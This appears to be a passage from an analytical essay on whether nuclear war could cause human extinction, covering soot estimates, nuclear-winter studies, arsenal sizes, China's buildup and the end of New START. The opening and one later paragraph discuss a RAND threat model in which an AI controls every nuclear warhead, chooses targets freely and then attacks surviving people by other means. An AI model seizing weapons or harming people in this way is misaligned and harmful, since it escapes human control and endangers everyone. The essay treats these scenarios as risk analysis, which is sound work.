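In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind Vermeer's article. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and for nuclear weapons they could not. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their finding that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

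Vermeer thinks extinction would be unlikely even if an AI controlled every warhead and chose the targets freely. He reasons partly that people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all, and partly that the fires would make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. His conclusion therefore depends on the limits of the weapons themselves, not on safeguards that keep an AI away from them.

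The comparison with the asteroid is almost certainly right about quantity, since even burning every city in the world would probably emit no more than about a tenth as much soot. But it would show that people are safe only if the asteroid's soot were close to the smallest amount that could kill everyone, and nobody knows that amount. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that scholars disagree about whether humans would survive such an impact. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks survival is possible but the risk of extinction is high, while others expect some populations to live. A tenth of the soot would very probably leave survivors if the impact itself would. But even a tenth might kill everyone if the full impact would, because the effect on sunlight levels off as the soot increases.

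Vermeer's argument from numbers and dispersal is better, though he applies it to the explosions, not the smoke. About 3.5 billion people live outside towns and cities, in places that an attack meant to make the most smoke would have little reason to target. Many of them grow food or live near people who do. The winter would reach all of them, but they would be spread across hundreds of thousands of places with different supplies, climates and neighbours.

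The RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable, also warn that there could be a high risk of extinction even if a viable population survived, because a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. One commenter, replying to Ladish under *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, similarly argues that people could no longer deflect an asteroid if a war permanently ended industrial technology, but thinks such a permanent loss is fairly unlikely. Another commenter, under *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, doubts that nuclear war would cause extinction directly but worries about lasting damage to international cooperation and liberal democracy.

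These later dangers matter, but they act on a different timescale. The winter would be largely over within 10 or 15 years, while asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth many millions of years apart. A few thousand survivors who found food could grow to millions within several centuries. Small populations would be in most danger in the first decades, when one epidemic or failed harvest could wipe out a community, so having several communities would help most then. An AI that survived the war might also attack the remaining people by non-nuclear means, but any resulting deaths would not be due to the smoke.

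### Does failing to find a route show that there is none?

Existential Risk Observatory objected that the RAND researchers had tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves. The three researchers' failure to find a way to kill everyone doesn't show that none exists. RAND's hypothesis makes this problem worse, because only a scenario that is "conclusively" an extinction threat would refute it. A scenario with a one in five chance of killing everyone would not be enough.

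The objection is strong against a general claim that AI could never cause extinction, because nobody can list everything a very capable system might invent. It is much weaker against a limit on smoke from existing weapons. However clever the attacker, there are about 12,000 warheads, and the world's cities contain a limited amount of wood, plastic and oil. Better planning could bring the soot closer to the maximum those cities could produce, but it could not add fuel. Calculating that maximum doesn't require guessing the attacker's plan, because it assumes that all the fuel burns, and no choice of targets in the cities could burn more.

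The objection becomes somewhat stronger again once the soot is in the air, because the limit applies to the mass of soot rather than the number of deaths, and no one has modelled hunger at several times 150 Tg. Such deep darkness might have an effect that would kill every group with stored food and that researchers have overlooked, as they overlooked nuclear winter until the 1980s. The attacker's intelligence would matter little, because the smoke would have the same effect whoever made it. Researchers could investigate this possibility directly by running climate and food models for soot levels between 150 and 1,000 Tg.

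## The Cold War peak, China's buildup and future arsenals

How much smoke an attack could make depends on the number of weapons and on how much there is to burn, and the two have moved in opposite directions since the 1980s. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986, almost six times as many as today. But cities in 1986 had less than half as many people as today's, so they probably had less than half as much fuel.

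### How far the arsenals have fallen

The world had 48,000 nuclear weapons in 1975, 65,000 in 1985 and about 12,500 in 2023, according to a National Academies footnote. That is a fall of 74 percent since 1975 and 81 percent since 1985. The National Academies say the number has fallen by about 90 percent since the studies of those years, which the footnote doesn't support for the world as a whole. From the 1986 peak to 2026, the fall is 83 percent.

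The 90 percent figure does fit the two largest military stockpiles. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 39,000 in the 1980s. The American stockpile is now 88 percent below its peak, and Russia's is 89 percent below the Soviet peak. The world total has fallen less because it also includes retired warheads and the arsenals of seven other countries. An arsenal cut by 83 percent is about 70 percent larger than one cut by 90 percent.

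Total yield has fallen at least as steeply as the number of warheads. In *The Baseline Nuclear Exchange*, a chapter of its 1985 report, the US National Research Council counted about 50,000 American and Soviet weapons with a total yield of 13,000 Mt. The half meant for long-range and major regional missions carried 12,000 Mt. The other half, with an average yield of 40 kt, were mostly small weapons for battlefields, air defence and hunting submarines.

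Later counts of the Cold War arsenals are higher than the council's. The world had about 14,000 Mt in 1986 if the roughly 20,000 warheads the council missed were all small, or about 18,000 Mt if they were of average yield. Today's total inventory is roughly 1,750 to 2,630 Mt, between a tenth and a fifth of that.

### What the studies of the 1980s assumed

Of the studies, the 1975 panel's considered the most explosive power, up to 5,500 very large explosions totalling 10,000 Mt, but it concentrated on dust and predicted the least harm to the climate. In 1983 the TTAPS group assumed 5,000 Mt in its main scenario and estimated 225 Tg of smoke. It also calculated that just 100 Mt over major cities could keep land below freezing for months, even in summer.

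The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) used a baseline war in which the two sides exploded half their weapons, about 25,000 with a total yield of 6,500 Mt. The often-quoted figures of 25,100 weapons and 8,500 Mt come from a second case, which added a hundred 20 Mt weapons aimed at very strongly protected targets without changing the cities hit or the smoke from them.

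Some 3,500 warheads with a combined yield of 1,500 Mt struck urban areas. That is 28 percent of the 12,500 long-range and major regional weapons in the war. (Applying the 28 percent to all 25,000 weapons would give 7,000, twice what the council assumed.) The council spread these strikes over the 1,000 largest urban areas of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. A third of the area they exposed to fire overlapped, so only 1,000 Mt counted:

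smoke = 1,000 Mt × 250 km² per Mt × 40 kg/m² × 0.75 × 0.02 = 150 Tg

The last two numbers are the share of the fuel that burns and the share of burned fuel that stays in the air as smoke after rain has removed half. Forest fires added 30 Tg, bringing the total to 180 Tg, slightly less than the 200 Tg of smoke that ordinary fires worldwide gave off each year. But ordinary smoke contains less soot, and almost all of it stays in the lowest kilometre of the air and is gone within ten days.

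| Study | Total yield | Smoke | Soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 Mt | 225 Tg | about 68 Tg |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 Mt | 180 Tg | about 30 Tg from cities |
| Toon and colleagues, 2008 | 440 Mt | – | 180 Tg |

The two 180 Tg figures match by coincidence. The council's is for smoke, of which a fifth was soot, while Toon's is for soot alone. For each megaton used on cities, Toon's group gets about 20 times as much soot as the council did. Its fires burn five times the area, because they are larger for the same yield and never overlap, and each square kilometre burned puts four times as much soot into the air. The difference in methods therefore explains most of why Toon's smaller, more recent war appears to make more smoke than the council's.

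### Why six times the warheads would not have made six times the smoke

In the council's scenario, 3,500 urban strikes used 7 percent of the two countries' weapons and burned half the area of the 1,000 cities. The other 46,500 weapons could at most have doubled the smoke from those cities by burning the other half.

The council had not tried to find the most smoke possible. It assumed that neither side would choose targets to harm the biosphere, attack cities in countries outside the war, or strike forests or oil fields to burn them. An attacker who wanted smoke could have burned every city in the world, but there was less to burn than there is now, because about 2 billion people lived in towns and cities in 1986, compared with 4.6 billion today. The table compares 1986 with today, using Toon's values for fuel per person, soot and rain.

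| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 70,300 | 12,187 |
| Total yield | 14,000–18,000 Mt | 1,750–2,630 Mt |
| People in towns and cities | about 2 billion | about 4.6 billion |
| Soot if every city burned | 350 Tg | 800 Tg |
| Most soot from the arsenal, if each warhead burns 87 km² | 350 Tg | 450 Tg |
| Most soot from the arsenal, if each megaton burns 250 km² | 350 Tg | 190–280 Tg |

The peak arsenal reaches the fuel limit in both of the last two rows. Even at the council's 250 km² per megaton, it could have burned at least 3.5 million km², nearly twice today's urban land. Today's arsenal falls short of the limit in both rows, but the limit is now more than twice as high as it was in 1986. Compared with an attacker today, an attacker in 1986 could therefore have made anywhere from a fifth less smoke to nearly twice as much.

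These figures use 11 tonnes of fuel per person for both years. Halving that for poor countries lowers both limits, but today's is still about twice the other.

Disarmament has greatly reduced the smoke from a war fought on military plans, though it has hardly changed the most smoke an attacker could make on purpose. In the council's scenario, fires burned 250,000 km² of city. In the National Academies' large scenario of 2025, 88 Mt explodes in or next to urban areas, which would burn 22,000 km² by the council's rule. At the same soot per square kilometre, those fires would make 2.6 Tg of soot, compared with 30 Tg in the council's scenario. Toon's assumptions give 25 to 36 Tg for the newer scenario, but they would raise the older figure as well. A war fought on military plans today would therefore probably make around a tenth of the smoke that its equivalent would have made in 1985.

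### How fast China is building

China has the fastest-growing arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate it at about 620 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), but they can match the US government's count of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos. Their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, lists most Chinese warheads at 425 kt and a few at several megatons. The total is roughly 280 to 310 Mt, including a guess for the types with no listed yield. That is about two fifths of the American stockpile's yield, from a sixth as many warheads.

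In its December 2025 annual report, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon said China's stockpile stayed "in the low 600s through 2024" because production had slowed. It still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Reaching 1,000 from 620 would take 76 to 95 new warheads a year. China added only about 20 in 2025, according to SIPRI figures in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

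In its 2022 report, the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads in 2035, but it has left that figure out of every report since. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate from 2019 to 2023. They consider such growth feasible but uncertain, partly because of the supply of plutonium and enriched uranium. China's 2023 stocks of these materials would be enough for about 1,000 warheads. Building many more would require new production, perhaps from two reactors that China describes as civilian.

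American forecasts of Chinese warheads have been too high before. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 count was in the low 200s. These errors are a reason not to treat the current forecast of 1,000 as settled, though satellite images showing hundreds of new silos support it.

Analysts also disagree about how far the growth will go. President Trump said in November 2026 that China would catch up with the United States within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. Matching today's American stockpile in that time would take about 310 new warheads a year, roughly 15 times the 2025 rate. In *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) finds from Chinese sources that China has long sized its force to its main adversary, now the United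 States, and finds no rush to parity. If Zhang is right, the eventual size of China's arsenal depends partly on what the United States builds.

### Warheads in China and fuel in its cities

China's growth increases the smoke a nuclear war could produce, because it adds both warheads to fire and material that would burn in an attack on China.

China's extra warheads would raise the upper bound only slightly. A Chinese stockpile of 1,500 would increase the world's inventory by 7 percent. Because doubling the soot takes three to four times as many strikes, 7 percent more warheads would make only about 4 percent more soot. The world's total yield would grow more, by 14 to 21 percent, because Chinese warheads are powerful. If soot depends on total yield rather than the number of warheads, it might rise by as much as an eighth.

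The warheads China is adding matter more in a war with the United States. The National Academies assumed 500 Chinese warheads and a war with 400 explosions, 180 of them in or next to urban areas. If the explosions increased in proportion, a stockpile of 1,500 would mean 1,200 explosions, with 540 in or next to urban areas, more than in the Academies' large war scenario between the United States and Russia.

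Changes in the amount of fuel in cities have probably altered the upper bound on soot more than changes in warheads could. About 260 million people lived in Chinese towns and cities in 1986, and about 940 million do now. Assuming half of Toon's 11 tonnes of fuel per person, burning all of China's cities in 1986 would have put about 23 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. Today it would put up about 80 Tg with the same fuel per person, or 165 Tg if urban China now has as much fuel per person as the rich countries had in 1980.

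No survey has shown which of those two figures is more accurate, and both could be too high because much of what China built in these decades is concrete. Even so, the growth of its cities could have raised the limit by tens of teragrams, whereas the next several hundred Chinese warheads would add a few percent to the smoke the world's arsenals could make.

### After New START

New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did too. Trump called the idea good but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to *Гатилов*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on remarks by the diplomat Gennady Gatilov. That left the two countries without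 a formal arms control treaty for the first time since the 1970s.

Moscow said it intended to keep observing the limits. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Those six months ended in August without a new treaty.

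In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement did not repeat that condition, which is a small sign of movement.

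The United States and Russia, the former treaty partners, could each expand their deployed forces most quickly by loading warheads they already have. If the United States loaded all its stored warheads and Russia loaded the 810 it stores for long-range forces, the world's deployed warheads would rise from about 4,000 to at most 6,750. On Toon's assumptions, the soot from a sudden attack with the deployed force would rise from about 160 Tg to between 210 and 220 Tg. The maximum from the full inventory would not change, because it already includes the stored warheads.

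A slower way to enlarge arsenals is to rebuild warheads from old parts. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, but at most about 4,000 of the second stages that give modern weapons most of their yield. If it rebuilt 4,000 complete warheads, the world total would be about 16,000.

The number of nuclear warheads in military stockpiles is rising, although the total inventory is still shrinking because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes the yearly count, expects the total to start rising too, as dismantling slows and countries deploy new weapons faster.

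### Could richer countries build far more?

One reader who replied to Ladish's post argued that the Cold War peak is a poor guide to how many weapons countries could afford. The United States spent about a tenth of its economic output on its armed forces in the 1950s and 1960s, and about a thirtieth when the comment appeared. At the old rate, with half the money going to nuclear weapons, the country could spend about $1 trillion a year on them. The reader estimated the full cost of a long-range missile at $50 million to $100 million. On that basis, he thought the United States and China could each build more than 20,000 missiles, with several warheads apiece, and reach millions of warheads within a decade or so.

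The total depends heavily on the price of warheads. If a missile carries five warheads and each one after the first costs $20 million, the reader's figure per weapon, $1 trillion a year buys about 6,000 to 8,000 missiles. Each country could then build roughly 300,000 to 400,000 warheads in ten years. He expected mass production to lower the price and thought AI and robotics could expand the economy enough to multiply the numbers further.

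Nuclear material is a limit as well as money. China's plutonium and enriched uranium would be enough for about 1,000 warheads, so 300,000 would need some 300 times as much, and the factories to process it. No government has shown an interest in building that many. Even so, governments chose to shrink their arsenals to today's size, and a determined arms race could pass the old peak.

### What the extra warheads would burn

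Even a vast arsenal could burn each city only once. The table shows how much soot one more 100 kt warhead would add at different population densities if it burned 87 km² of unburned ground.

| Where the fire burns | People per km² | Fuel load | Soot added | Warheads needed for 1 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense district | 5,000 | 55 kg/m² | 0.076 Tg | 13 |
| Average urban land | 2,400 | 26 kg/m² | 0.037 Tg | 27 |
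| Thinly settled edge | 550 | 6 kg/m² | 0.008 Tg | 120 |
| Farmland with villages | 220 | 2.4 kg/m² | 0.003 Tg | 300 |

The last row spreads the world's 3.5 billion rural people over about 16 million km² of cropland. Burning all of it would take more than 180,000 warheads and nominally add about 600 Tg of soot, but very little of that would reach the stratosphere. In the Livermore simulations, smoke from fires with 10 kg of fuel per square metre stayed in the lower atmosphere, and farmland with villages has only about a quarter as much fuel. The table assumes that rain removes a fifth of the soot everywhere, which is far too little for such weak fires.

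A smaller increase could matter more than those 180,000 warheads. On Toon's assumptions, today's inventory could make about 450 Tg of smoke, and photosynthesis would largely stop somewhere between 570 and 750 Tg. At average urban density, the attacker would need between 15,000 and 20,000 warheads of 100 kt to reach that range. If each megaton burned only 250 km², it would take two to four times today's total yield. A return to the Cold War peak would be enough in either case, because cities now have the fuel they lacked in 1986. About 22,000 warheads of 100 kt in the first case, or 76,000 in the second, would burn all the world's urban land, and more weapons would add almost no smoke.

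Urban growth has no such cutoff. If the urban population rose by half and fuel per person stayed the same, the limit would also rise by half, to about 1,200 Tg. An attacker would need enough warheads to reach the new districts, but some of the growth would be in taller and fuller buildings on land that existing weapons could already burn.

If Toon's critics are right that only about 6 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, at most about 60 Tg would get there, whether 20,000 or a million warheads start the fires. More warheads could still make more fallout, which doesn't depend on how much there is to burn. The reader who imagined millions of warheads also worried about weapons designed to spread more radiation, and about biological weapons used in the same war. But he put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause human extinction by 2100 well below 0.1 percent.
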